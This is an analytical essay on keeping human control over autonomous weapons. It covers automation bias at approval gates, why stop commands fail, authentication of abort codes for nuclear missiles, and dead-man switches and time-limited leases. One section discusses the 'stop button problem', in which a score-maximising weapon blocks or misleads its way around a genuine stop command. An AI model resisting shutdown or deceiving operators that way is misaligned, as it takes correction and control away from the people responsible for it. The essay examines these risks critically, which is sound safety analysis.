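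Having to commit to an answer before receiving the AI's probably helped the participants, whereas an operator at a gate usually sees the machine's label first. Asking operators to classify a target before showing them the label might reduce automation bias, but it would add a few seconds.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, which is close to the total expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, four of nine conditions), rather than only those in which the AI disagreed with them. The 45 percent therefore can't serve as w. A gate would be ruinous in air defence if trained officers withheld correct fire that often, but the rate at which they would do so remains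 uncertain.

Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. This is sensible behaviour, but the experimenters had assigned right and wrong answers at random, so the label did not indicate whether a particular answer was correct. An undeserved "extensively tested" label on a weapon could mislead the operators who pay most attention to it.

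### Rare errors and short deadlines

When a machine becomes more reliable, its human supervisor can become worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut a machine's error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but operators, who now rarely see a mistake, begin to miss seven in ten instead of one in ten. The rate of uncaught errors then falls only from 0.1 percent to 0.07 percent.

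People also become less attentive when they watch a screen for a long time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Navies and armies can rotate operators and insert artificial targets to keep them attentive, but operators of a live weapon could confuse artificial targets with real ones.

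The evidence on time pressure is less clear than many critics of autonomous weapons assume. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues expected people planning missile strikes to rely more on automation when they had less time. Participants used the automation significantly more often, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using AI, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the consequences worse, since accuracy fell by more than the time limit alone would explain. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation of time pressure may have affected the result, and a pathologist with a deadline is under less strain than an officer whose life may be in immediate danger.

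### The launchers on standby

John Hawley's studies of Patriot for the US Army Research Laboratory are the best-known work on automation bias in a real weapon crew. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses his findings to argue that people who supervise a system tend to end up ratifying its decisions. ARI adds that before the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the Army had responded to the loss of the Tornado by ordering crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody took a deliberate step.

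This improvised gate failed because the order that prepared the launchers also let the system fire. Hawley concluded that the officer who gave the order either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. A proper gate needs a control used only to authorize fire at a specific target, and nothing else the crew does to the weapon should open the gate.

ARI also cites Hawley for a claim that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between the detection of the Tornado and the missile's impact, but the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry put the time to decide at about a minute. If the operator had only ten seconds, the problem was too little time, whereas with a minute it was mainly bad information. The board investigated that particular loss, so its figure is probably better. Cummings's ten seconds may describe only the time the system allowed for a veto.

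### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

The most disputed example of rapid approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers said the military knew that about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong.

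The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target meets the legal definitions. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds is probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

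None of this shows how long the checks took. The officers spoke anonymously, and nobody outside the military has published records of the approvals. But the military described what its directives require, not how long officers spent following them. Kahn and colleagues' explanation is also compatible with short checks, since commanders who accept a certain error rate may see little reason to look for the errors. Even if one officer's check was short, there may have been further checks before the strike.

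If the testimony is accurate, the check would have caught very few errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people were marked wrongly, and checking each person's sex exposed ten of those errors. The officer would still have approved the other 90, men the system had mistaken for militants, who made up 9 percent of the list. He said he handled dozens of targets a day. Even 60 would have taken him only 20 minutes, so the speed of an incoming threat can't explain why he checked them so quickly.

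### Whether a fast gate is only a formality

Critics of such approvals argue that a fast gate gives the appearance of human control without its benefits. They assume that machines produce requests faster than people can examine them, that people without time to examine a request rely on the machine's recommendation, and that people who do this miss nearly all of the machine's errors. They argue that a gate that catches almost no errors is no safer than no gate.

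The premise about speed is true of a large missile raid, where physical limits create the human bottleneck. It is much less true of planned strikes, where the bottleneck is largely due to staffing, because the number of requests depends on how many people commanders assign and how long they are willing to wait.

There is reasonable experimental evidence that hurried people tend to rely on the machine, but not that they miss nearly all its errors. Kahn and colleagues' cadets had at most ten seconds for their first answer and still rejected most of the bad advice, although they could see the aircraft for themselves. The claim that people miss nearly all the errors is much more convincing when the operator sees only what the computer has concluded, as the Patriot crew more or less did.

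The last premise is the weakest. Even if an operator approves every request, the weapon still stops when he collapses or the link fails, because no approval arrives. He can also refuse the next request once it is obvious that the last shot hit friendly forces. An inattentive operator therefore still limits how far an error spreads, as long as each approval covers only a small step.

Nevertheless, a poor gate can be worse than a system that everyone knows is automatic if engineers accept a higher machine error rate because they expect a person to check, and the person doesn't. For example, if the machine has a 1 percent error rate and no operator, 1 percent of shots are wrong. If engineers let the machine's error rate rise to 3 percent and add an operator who misses seven errors in ten, 2.1 percent are wrong.

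### What a better gate costs

The simplest remedy is to spend longer on each target. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 proposed targets finishes in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the work takes 167 hours, or about two eight-hour days for a team of ten. That delay matters little for a list of buildings. If the targets are people, some will have moved before the approval arrives, and there is no time for such a review when intercepting an incoming missile.

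ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It supports the figure partly with a study of drivers, who gained little awareness of the traffic around them in under three seconds and continued to improve until about seven. Five seconds is probably too short, because judging whether a radar track is an airliner is harder than keeping track of familiar objects like cars on a motorway. ARI calls five seconds a bare minimum, and itself argues that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. A minimum delay also doesn't guarantee a confirmation gate. Unless the law requires the weapon to wait for a person's approval, a manufacturer could comply with a weapon that fires after five seconds if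 nobody vetoes it.

Another remedy is to send people fewer requests so that they can check each one more carefully. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 identifications, 100 of them wrong, and can pick out 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 80 of the errors. Operators who have ten times as long for each case might miss only one error in ten, or eight in all. If the weapon acts on the other 9,000 identifications without confirmation, 20 more errors get through, making 28. A hurried operator who saw all 10,000 and missed seven errors in ten would have let through 70. But 90 percent of the attacks would then go ahead without human confirmation, including the errors about which the machine was most confident. Withholding fire in those 9,000 cases would avoid this, but would make the weapon much less useful.

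Better requests may also hide more of the judgement from the person who confirms them. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents built on large language models that would combine reports from many sensors into one picture. In one of her examples, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour, a camera measures one at 38, and the agent treats both readings as the same vehicle. If there are actually two, the operator still sees a single clear target and has no reason to ask about the other. Davidovic argues that the operator's judgement is then ineffectual, because the agent has already selected what to look for and interpreted the evidence.

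She accepts that it is unclear how far militaries have adopted such agents for this purpose. Her conclusion also depends on the operator being unable to revisit the agent's interpretation. A display that kept the two measurements visible and marked where the agent had merged them would return some of the judgement to the operator. However, an operator who examined every merger would lose the speed that made the agent attractive.

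The remaining option is to confirm earlier, when nobody is in a hurry. Ships' crews already do this when they enter the rules for an automatic mode. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) defend a broader version in *Meaningful Human Command*. They think controlling each act of a capable machine is micromanagement, and propose that people command machines as many Western armies aim to command their subordinates. The commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, then leaves the execution to others.

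Armies can do this with people when commander and subordinate trust each other and share an understanding of the problem, as Hepworth and colleagues explain. They concede that several of these principles apply to machines only in some contexts. A lieutenant with orders to destroy any vehicle that crosses a bridge would probably hold fire if the next one were a school bus, even without instructions about buses. A machine with the same orders would hold fire only if its designers or commander had anticipated the bus. People who confirm earlier have to foresee more such cases, and they know less about what will be on the bridge.

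## Why a stop command may not take effect

People who give permission early, by entering rules or switching on an automatic mode, depend more on being able to withdraw it later. The overrun formula holds only if a stop command eventually works, but a command can fail completely. The command has to pass through the whole termination channel, from the operator's control to the mechanism that halts the weapon. This channel may include a radio, a satellite, a receiver, software and a motor.

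### Four ways a command can fail

Sometimes nobody sends a stop command, as happened for almost five minutes while USS Gettysburg was firing at American jets. If somebody does send one, it may not reach the weapon, perhaps because a drone has flown behind a hill. The weapon's computer may receive the command but reject it, for example because it carries last week's code. Finally, the weapon may not carry out a command its computer has accepted, because a part has broken or a missile is too close to its target to turn away.

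Fixing one of these failures does not fix the others. With a clearer display, an operator may send the command sooner, but the signal still won't reach a drone behind a hill, and a stronger transmitter won't help if the code is wrong. The command has to get through all four stages, so even small failure rates compound. If each stage works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the command stops the weapon only 81 percent of the time. A perfect radio would raise that to just 86 percent.

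Once an operator has pressed the stop switch, any failure that follows looks the same to him, because the weapon keeps firing. He may press the switch again when he should try another radio or tell people to take cover. If the weapon sent separate reports when it received the command, accepted it and halted, he could tell where the fault was, provided the reports reached him.

Crews can find some faults beforehand by testing the channel. Suppose a hidden fault breaks it once every 1,000 days on average. If the crew tests it every 30 days, a fault goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, so the channel is out of order roughly 1.5 percent of the time. Daily tests would cut this to 0.05 percent. The last stage can be hard to test, because testing a missile's self-destruct charge destroys the missile. In 2017, an American interceptor destroyed itself after a sailor marked its target as friendly,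 which showed that its abort mechanism worked.

### Repeating the command

If a radio link is poor, the obvious remedy is to keep sending the command. Suppose the link loses each attempt with probability q, and that losing one attempt makes no difference to the next. The chance that none of k attempts arrives is then:

q × q × ... × q = q^k

If q is 0.5 and the operator's equipment sends one command a second, the chance that no command has arrived after 10 seconds is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. On average, one command is lost before one gets through, which adds a second to the delay. A gun that fires 75 rounds a second would fire 75 more rounds in that time.

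Repeating the command helps less on a worse link. If q is 0.9, it takes 66 attempts to reduce the chance of total failure to 0.1 percent. A gun with the magazine and rate of fire of Phalanx would run out of ammunition after about 21 seconds. At one attempt a second, there is an 11 percent chance that all 21 attempts made in that time would fail. Sending ten commands a second would help, but probably by less than the formula predicts, because a burst of interference that destroys one message is likely to destroy the ones sent just before and after it.

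The formula fails altogether when one cause blocks every attempt. Jamming, which drowns a signal in radio noise, can last as long as the jammer keeps transmitting. A ridge blocks the signal until the drone flies clear of it, and a destroyed antenna blocks it until somebody replaces the antenna. If b is the chance of a complete block, the chance that no command arrives is:

b + (1 - b)q^k

Assume a 2 percent chance (b) that a block defeats every attempt to send the stop command, and a 50 percent chance (q) that any one attempt fails when there is no such block. The chance of failure is then about 2.1 percent after ten attempts, roughly 20 times what the simpler formula gives by ignoring the block, and it is still 2 percent after a thousand. If the block persists, only fuel, ammunition or time limits the overrun, unless the designers have made the weapon's permission lapse when it receives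 no signal.

Some signal blackouts are predictable. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, explain that when a ballistic missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere, electrically charged gas surrounds it and blocks radio signals. Re-entry and descent together last about a minute, and the link might return only for the few seconds before detonation. Repeating a command during the blackout doesn't help, so the sender has to act before it starts.

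A second path to the weapon, such as a satellite link alongside a direct radio, usually helps more than repeating the command. If each path has a 2 percent chance of being blocked and the blocks are unrelated, both are blocked 0.04 percent of the time. But if a quarter of the blocks affect both paths, perhaps because the two links share a receiver, both are blocked at least 0.5 percent of the time.

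### The two generals problem

An operator who keeps sending a stop command may not know whether it has arrived. The weapon can send an acknowledgement, but the link may lose that too. Computer scientists study this difficulty through the two generals problem, or coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

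*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will.

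General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A won't attack yet, because A doesn't know that B received it. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives, so A now knows that B has the plan. But B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then A doesn't know whether that message arrived. Even though every message arrives, the generals never become certain enough to attack.

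No cleverer exchange would work, and the proof is short. Suppose some procedure guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages after which they attack. The general who sends the last of those messages can't know whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. The other general would then have to attack too, because the procedure never lets one attack alone. They would therefore attack after one fewer delivered message, so that number wasn't the smallest. The smallest number can't be zero, because B would then never have heard of the plan.

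Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, but each message that arrives adds at most one of these levels. *Common knowledge revisited* states in its second theorem that under any correct procedure, neither general ever attacks.

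Although the theorem rules out certainty, an attack can still be very likely to succeed. If A decides to attack at dawn regardless and sends ten messengers, each with an even chance of getting through, there is only about a 0.1 percent chance that B won't hear of the plan. This estimate again relies on knowing how often messages get lost, and *A computer scientist looks at game theory* warns that this probability is often hard to characterise in the situations the puzzle is meant to represent.

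If two gun batteries were each willing to stop only when certain that the other would stop at the same time, they could not coordinate a stop over a radio that might lose any message. But Halpern and Moses show that weaker kinds of coordination, such as both sides acting within a bounded time of each other, are possible in many practical systems. For instance, if every message were sure to arrive within three seconds, one battery could stop and tell the other to stop, and both would be silent within about three seconds.

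A single weapon can stop after receiving one valid command, without reaching agreement with the operator or confirming that the operator has learned it stopped. A design that kept firing until the operator confirmed receiving its acknowledgement would needlessly introduce the two generals problem. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that remote stop commands can't work.

Acknowledgements are useful because someone may need to know that the weapon has stopped before walking in front of it. Suppose the link loses half the messages in each direction, and the weapon acknowledges every command it receives. The operator then has a one in four chance of receiving an acknowledgement for each attempt. After ten attempts, the chance that he has heard nothing is 0.75^10, or about 5.6 percent, but the chance that the weapon has missed every command is only 0.1 percent. If he has heard nothing,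 there is therefore still about a 98 percent chance that the weapon has stopped.

That figure assumes that transmissions are lost independently of one another. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the link is completely blocked, the chance that a silent weapon has stopped falls to about 72 percent. The operator should then treat it as live and keep people away from it.

### Telling a genuine command from a forged one

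If a weapon obeyed every stop command it received, an enemy could disable it by sending one. Designers therefore have to make the weapon authenticate commands, or check that they come from someone entitled to give them, for example by requiring a secret code. A stricter check makes forged stop commands less likely to work, but it can also make the weapon reject more genuine ones.

*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) gives the example of a code of 32 binary digits, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the weapon's receiver accepts only 100 tries, an enemy guessing at random has about a 1 in 43 million chance of finding the code. But a genuine sender also has to get all 32 digits through correctly. If noise changes each digit with a probability of 1 percent, a single transmission arrives intact only 72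 percent of the time.

If the designers let the weapon accept a code even with one wrong digit, it would accept a genuine transmission 96 percent of the time. However, 33 different codes would then work instead of one, so the enemy's chance of guessing one would rise to about 1 in 1.3 million. The gain in reliability seems worth the added risk, and error-correcting codes or a few repetitions would improve the balance further.

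The harder trade-off is how many people should hold the codes that authenticate a stop command. If many people hold them, an enemy is more likely to steal one. If only a few do, the person who notices a mistake may be unable to send a valid command in time. Frequent code changes make a stolen code less useful, but the weapon and its operator can end up with different codes because neither can be certain that the other has switched, a form of the two generals' problem. A practical remedy is for the weapon to accept both the old and new codes for a while, but this also gives a thief longer to use the old one.

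Whether it is worse to obey a forged stop command or reject a genuine one depends on the weapon. A forged stop would waste the flight of a drone hunting supply trucks, but it could leave a ship without its last defence against a missile. Rejecting a genuine stop could leave either weapon firing at friendly forces. Designers can reduce the conflict between these risks by making a weapon easier to stop than to restart. For example, several people might have authority to halt a ship's gun, while only the officer in charge could turn it back on. This works if the officer can restart the gun quickly after a false stop, but it doesn't help with a missile that self-destructs when stopped, because the missile can't be restarted.

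### Destroying a nuclear missile after launch

The longest-running argument over forged stop commands concerns nuclear missiles. Range safety officers can destroy missiles that go astray in tests, but the United States has never put a similar destruct mechanism on missiles that carry nuclear warheads. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought this was hard to reconcile with a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country had promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon that it launched by accident or without authorisation.

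He proposed adding a receiver and a destruct mechanism to each missile. Satellites or sensors near the silo would report the launch to a control centre. If the people with launch authority decided that the launch was not genuine, they would send the missile a secret code through satellites. He calculated that a satellite transmitter with a peak power of 12 watts would be enough, even from geostationary orbit.

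Destroying the missile while its engines were still burning would be simplest, since test missiles already carry the equipment to do this. But the engines burn for only about five minutes, and detecting the launch, establishing that nobody had authorised it and sending the order could take longer. Frankel therefore preferred to destroy the warhead later, high above the Earth.

A signal that only disarmed the warhead would be cheaper, but the country in the missile's path would still see it coming and might retaliate. An ordinary explosive charge might not convince that country either, because the launching side could fake the explosion. Frankel suggested a very small nuclear explosion in space, because satellites could detect its X-rays. Cruise missiles fly slowly enough that the launching side could instead disarm them and turn them towards the ocean.

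Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had long opposed mechanisms of this kind. Allen and Levin report that General Thomas Power, an early commander, thought people with the right knowledge could use one to turn the weapons into duds. An enemy that stole the codes might destroy much of a retaliatory strike in flight, and an enemy that only believed it could do this might be more willing to attack first.

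Frankel replied that each code would be a random number, so learning one would reveal nothing about the others, and that the missile would accept too few tries for guessing to work. Frankel added that codes for different groups of missiles could be kept in different places, and that a code could be divided among several centres so that a spy in one of them could not use it.

Dividing a code among several centres can protect it against theft without making a genuine command much less reliable. Suppose a single centre has a 2 percent chance of losing its code to a spy and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in a crisis. If five such centres each hold part of a code and any three parts are enough, the chance of theft falls to about 0.008 percent, and the chance that the command can't be sent falls to about 0.9 percent. Requiring all five parts would make theft almost impossible, but the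 command couldn't be sent 41 percent of the time. These figures assume that the centres fail independently, which is least likely during a nuclear attack.

Frankel accepted that none of this could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". So Frankel added a second code, which the control centre could send after an authorised launch to switch off the destruct mechanism permanently and make any stolen destruct codes useless.

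Frankel's best reply to Strategic Air Command gives up the protection against stolen codes in one of the cases where it would matter most. In a launch on warning, leaders fire their missiles because they believe an attack is on its way. The warning may be false, as a Soviet one was in 1983, when the satellite system registered reflected sunlight as American missiles. Frankel would leave the destruct mechanism switched on after such a launch, so that leaders could use about 20 minutes of flight to check the warning. But an enemy with stolen codes could then destroy the missiles too, so leaders can't keep the chance to change their minds without accepting that risk.

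Leaders might also be readier to launch missiles if they could destroy them in flight. Frankel considered whether a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles and threatening not to destroy them, but thought 40 years of nuclear history made this unlikely. That history is limited evidence, because no president in those years could call off missiles after launch. Even if the abort worked perfectly, a bluff or a mistaken launch would be dangerous, because the other side would see the missiles within minutes and might fire its own before they were destroyed. Frankel's plan was to notify the other side immediately, but its leaders would have to believe the message while missiles were flying towards them.

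Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, reported that former senator Sam Nunn had revived the idea of self-destruct devices, proposing them as a cheaper and more effective protection than missile defence against accidental or unauthorised launches. In 2003, researchers at the policy research organisation RAND included the devices among ten ways to reduce nuclear risk. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), David Mosher, one of the researchers, was more enthusiastic about sensors outside missile silos that would show each country whether the other had launched. Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, described the destruct system as a medium-term step, five to seven years away.

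Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, a technology executive, wrote in 2024 that the United States still could not recall or disable a missile in flight. They want Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman III, to have an abort mechanism that uses a secure one-way link, which would carry commands to the missile but no reply. The missile could be stopped without acknowledging the command, but leaders would need other evidence that the command had worked.

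Frankel shows that guessing a code is hopeless and that stealing enough codes can be made very difficult. But an enemy might also tamper with the electronics before they are installed, so he goes too far in concluding that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical basis for rejecting such controls on national security grounds. Allen and Levin acknowledge that their own proposal presumes secure electronics. A small risk of sabotage doesn't by itself rule out an abort mechanism, because a missile without one carries the risk of an unauthorised launch that nobody can reverse. Power's objection is much weaker for conventional missiles, since an enemy that destroyed a few of them in flight would not have disarmed a country.

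### Whether a weapon might resist a stop command

Some writers on AI also suggest that a weapon might receive a genuine stop command but prevent it from working because stopping conflicts with its goal. Colijn and Podar (2025) call this the "stop button problem" in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They argue that diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons wrongly assume that operators can always intervene.

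A system trained to choose the actions with the highest expected score might learn to block stop commands, even if it has no fear of being switched off. Suppose designers give it 10 points for completing a mission and none if someone stops it. If there is a 30 percent chance of a stop command, its expected score is 7 points if it leaves the command alone and 10 if it can block it. Designers could award points for obeying the command, but they would have to set the amount carefully, because if stopping earns more than finishing, the system has a reason to provoke a stop.

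To interfere with a stop command, a weapon would need to represent the command as something that affects its score and have some action that could block it. A computer that only tracks missiles and aims a gun meets neither condition. Software also could not block a switch that physically cuts power to the firing circuit, though a more capable system might still mislead the operator into not using it. The danger is greater if the stop command has to go through the same software that pursues the mission.

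Colijn and Podar support their claim that AI "resists shutdown" with a 2015 theoretical paper, *Corrigibility*, by Soares and colleagues, and an invented scenario. In the scenario, commanders try to recall a unit after a crisis has eased, but the system treats the recall as contradicting its instruction to "defend at all costs" and carries on. Colijn and Podar report no experiment in which a trained system blocked a stop command, and no case involving a fielded weapon. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that AI might resist shutdown.

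A weapon could also reject a genuine recall without any machine learning. If a programmer gave an order to defend a position higher priority than an order to withdraw, the weapon would reject the recall as programmed. Engineers can look for that fault by sending the recall during a test in which the two orders conflict. Passing the same test is less reassuring for a learned system, which may still fail in situations the engineers didn't try.

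## Dead-man switches, expiring permission and hard limits

A weapon that stops only on command will keep firing if an enemy jams the link. Engineers in other fields often design machines to run only while they receive a signal. A weapon designed this way would stop firing if it lost the link.

A dead-man switch changes a machine's state when a person's signal stops. A lease is permission that lapses at a set time unless somebody renews it. A hard limit caps time, area, ammunition or the number of engagements from the start, so it needs no signal in either direction.

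### The train driver's pedal

Many trains have a pedal or handle that the driver must hold in position. If the driver lets go, the train cuts its power and applies its brakes. Nobody has to work out what has happened to the driver, but the device works only if a driver who collapses lets go.

On 31 January 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, was probably incapacitated by an existing medical condition soon after leaving the station, according to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall* (2003). The train was at full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 kilometres an hour, killing him and six passengers.

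The pedal had to stay in a middle position, and pressing too hard or too lightly would apply the emergency brakes. But the driver weighed about 118 kilograms, and simulator tests found that people over 110 kilograms could hold the pedal in the middle with the weight of their legs alone. The pedals that investigators measured took 84 to 96 newtons to set (roughly the weight of nine kilograms) but released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, so a limp leg had to supply only about half the force that the driver had used to set the pedal.

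An instructor had reported the problem in 1988. The manufacturer first replied that it couldn't reproduce it, then that a driver would have to weigh more than 115 kilograms for it to occur. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the device safer in the 12 years before the accident. Some drivers also deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. All 29 cars in a random sample had marks consistent with this, although maintenance staff may have made some of them.

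A weight or a slumped driver can hold down a dead-man pedal, so vigilance devices require the driver to act from time to time. On some European trains, the driver has to release the pedal briefly every 30 seconds. Other devices count normal use of the controls as a sign of alertness. If the driver does nothing, the device shows a light, sounds a warning and finally applies the brakes. A study for the Waterfall inquiry concluded that such a device would have prevented the accident. The investigators still warned that a train could get into danger in less time than the shortest warning cycle.

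A gun can become dangerous much faster than a train. Only the more advanced railway devices could complete their cycle in under 60 seconds, whereas Phalanx can empty its magazine in about 21. If the cycle were cut to two seconds, the operator would probably soon press the button without thinking. A grip would work better for a gun. The operator would hold it only during an engagement, and letting go or clenching it would stop the firing. But a held grip shows only that somebody is probably there. It isn't fresh confirmation, because the operator can hold it while looking at the wrong aircraft.

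### Permission that runs out

Computer scientists developed leases for machines that may lose contact with each other. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a workstation that keeps its own copy of a file from a central server. With a 10-second lease, the workstation can use its copy for 10 seconds without checking whether the file has changed, because the server won't change the file in that time without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out before changing the file.

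A weapon's operator can likewise wait instead of relying on an acknowledgement. If he sends stop commands over a bad link and hears nothing, he can't be sure the weapon has stopped. With a lease, he can stop renewing it, wait for the term plus a small margin to pass, and then send people forward, provided the weapon's timer works.

The length of the wait is easy to derive. Suppose a supervisor issues the last renewal at time zero, and it permits force for L seconds. The weapon's timer may run late by up to ε seconds, and the gun takes up to s seconds to stop after the timer cuts it off. The force then ends no later than:

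L + ε + s

If each renewal lasts 10 seconds, clock error adds up to 0.1 seconds and the gun takes half a second to stop, the weapon will stop firing at most 10.6 seconds after the last renewal is sent. If that renewal never arrives, the weapon relies on an earlier one, which expires sooner. Lost messages can therefore only make the weapon stop earlier, however many are lost.

The lease's time limit is dependable but slow to take effect. A gun firing 75 rounds a second could fire 795 rounds in 10.6 seconds, on top of those it fires before the supervisor notices the mistake. A successful stop command takes a fraction of a second over a good link, so a weapon with a lease should also have a stop command and rely on the lease only when that command fails.

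An error in the lease holder's clock is dangerous only if the clock runs slow. As Gray and Cheriton explain, the holder may then keep using a lease that has expired, whereas a fast clock makes it give up the lease early. An ordinary quartz timer might drift by half a millisecond in 10 seconds, so the allowance for clock error can be tiny if the weapon only has to measure a duration. If the lease ends at a stated time of day, the weapon's clock has to agree with the issuer's, and an enemy might be able to shift the weapon's clock by sending false satellite navigation signals.

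The permission period must also start when the supervisor issues the renewal, rather than when the weapon receives it. Suppose a relay station holds a renewal for 60 seconds and the weapon starts a 10-second count on receipt. The weapon then has permission until 70 seconds after the supervisor issued the renewal, even if the supervisor decided to end the attack one second after issuing it. An enemy could cause the same failure by recording a renewal and transmitting it again. Because the delay has no upper limit, counting from receipt sets no limit on when the attack ends.

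In *T-Lease* (2021), a lease protocol for distributed systems, the holder starts its countdown when it sends its request. If a weapon did the same, any timing error would make its permission expire early rather than late, because the supervisor can issue the renewal only after the weapon has sent the request. The weapon would also have to number its requests and check the number in each reply, so that an old reply couldn't renew a later lease.

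This safety margin uses up part of the lease's term. Gray and Cheriton calculate the holder's usable time by subtracting the message delay and the clock allowance from the term. If a weapon times the lease from when it sends its request, over a satellite link with a 0.6-second round trip, a 10-second lease gives it about 9.3 usable seconds and a half-second lease gives it none.

They also treat two older designs as leases of zero and infinite length. With a zero-length lease, the workstation has to check before every use, much like a gun that needs confirmation before every shot. They calculated that a 10-second lease would cut the checking traffic to about a tenth of the zero-length level. That figure depends on how often people open files, so it can't be used to set how long a gun's permission should last. The gun's designers have to start from how much force they can tolerate after the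 last renewal.

### Leases in a simulated operating theatre

In *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking*, Tan, Wang and colleagues applied leases to machines that can injure people. In one kind of throat surgery, the ventilator must stop supplying oxygen before a laser fires, or the patient's windpipe can catch fire. It must then start again before the patient suffocates. The laser and ventilator communicate by radio through a base station, so either might miss the command to stop.

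Each machine therefore enters its risky state for a limited time, which Tan and colleagues set at about 20 seconds for the laser and 35 for the pause in ventilation. When the time runs out, the machine starts returning to its safe state even if it has received no command. The researchers prove that, if designers choose the times correctly, the laser always stops before the oxygen returns, however many messages the radio loses.

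Tests of the design used computers in place of the equipment, a volunteer who breathed as a screen directed, and a nearby Wi-Fi transmitter that caused interference. Another test used a camera that had to record a cart whenever the cart made a risky movement. In four half-hour trials with leases, the machines carried out 65 risky operations without breaking a safety rule, and 26 of those operations ended because a lease expired. In four trials without leases, the machines carried out 47 risky operations and broke the rules 20 times.

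The trials were small, and the machines without leases had no timer at all, so almost any time limit would have improved on them. The proof is stronger evidence, but it covers lost messages, not a broken timer or a laser that stays on after its computer sends the off command.

Tan and colleagues also simulated an alternative design in which the base station contacts every machine 20 times a second. It was equally safe and worked better over a very bad link. When half the messages failed, patients under the lease design could wait up to 31 seconds longer than necessary for oxygen after the surgeon cancelled the laser, compared with 0.7 seconds under the alternative. But with 12 pairs of machines sharing a channel, the alternative used up to 92 percent of the available radio time, while leases used at most 6 percent. A commander who controlled a large group of drones with very short leases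 could run out of radio capacity in the same way.

### How often a lease lapses by mistake

A lease can also lapse by accident. Suppose a link loses 10 percent of messages and the supervisor's equipment sends three renewals in each 10-second term. If the losses are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. An hour contains 360 terms, so the crew should expect about 0.36 accidental lapses an hour, or roughly one every three hours. With five renewals per term, the rate falls to about 0.004 an hour, or one in 12 days of continuous use.

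This estimate is somewhat too low if each renewal restarts the full term, because three losses in a row then cause a lapse even if they straddle two periods. The equipment sends 1,080 renewals an hour, and a lapse begins whenever one renewal arrives and the next three are lost. The expected number of lapses is therefore 1,080 × 0.9 × 0.001, or about one an hour. With five renewals per term, it is about 0.016 an hour, or one every two and a half days.

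Most of these lapses would be short. If the next renewal to arrive restores permission automatically, the weapon with three renewals per term lacks permission about 0.1 percent of the time. If a person has to confirm again after each lapse and takes 15 seconds, the figure is about 0.5 percent. Restoring permission automatically seems reasonable after a gap of a few seconds, but after a longer gap the information behind the original approval may be out of date.

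Real losses also come in clusters. If a ridge blocks the link for 15 seconds twice an hour, a 10-second lease will lapse about twice an hour however many renewals the equipment sends. A 20-second lease would last through those gaps, but a gun firing 75 rounds a second could then fire 750 more rounds after the last renewal than it could under the 10-second lease. A drone that attacks once every ten minutes would rarely make another attack in the extra 10 seconds, so slow weapons can have longer leases. Whether a weapon should stop mid-battle when its link fails depends on what it is protecting.

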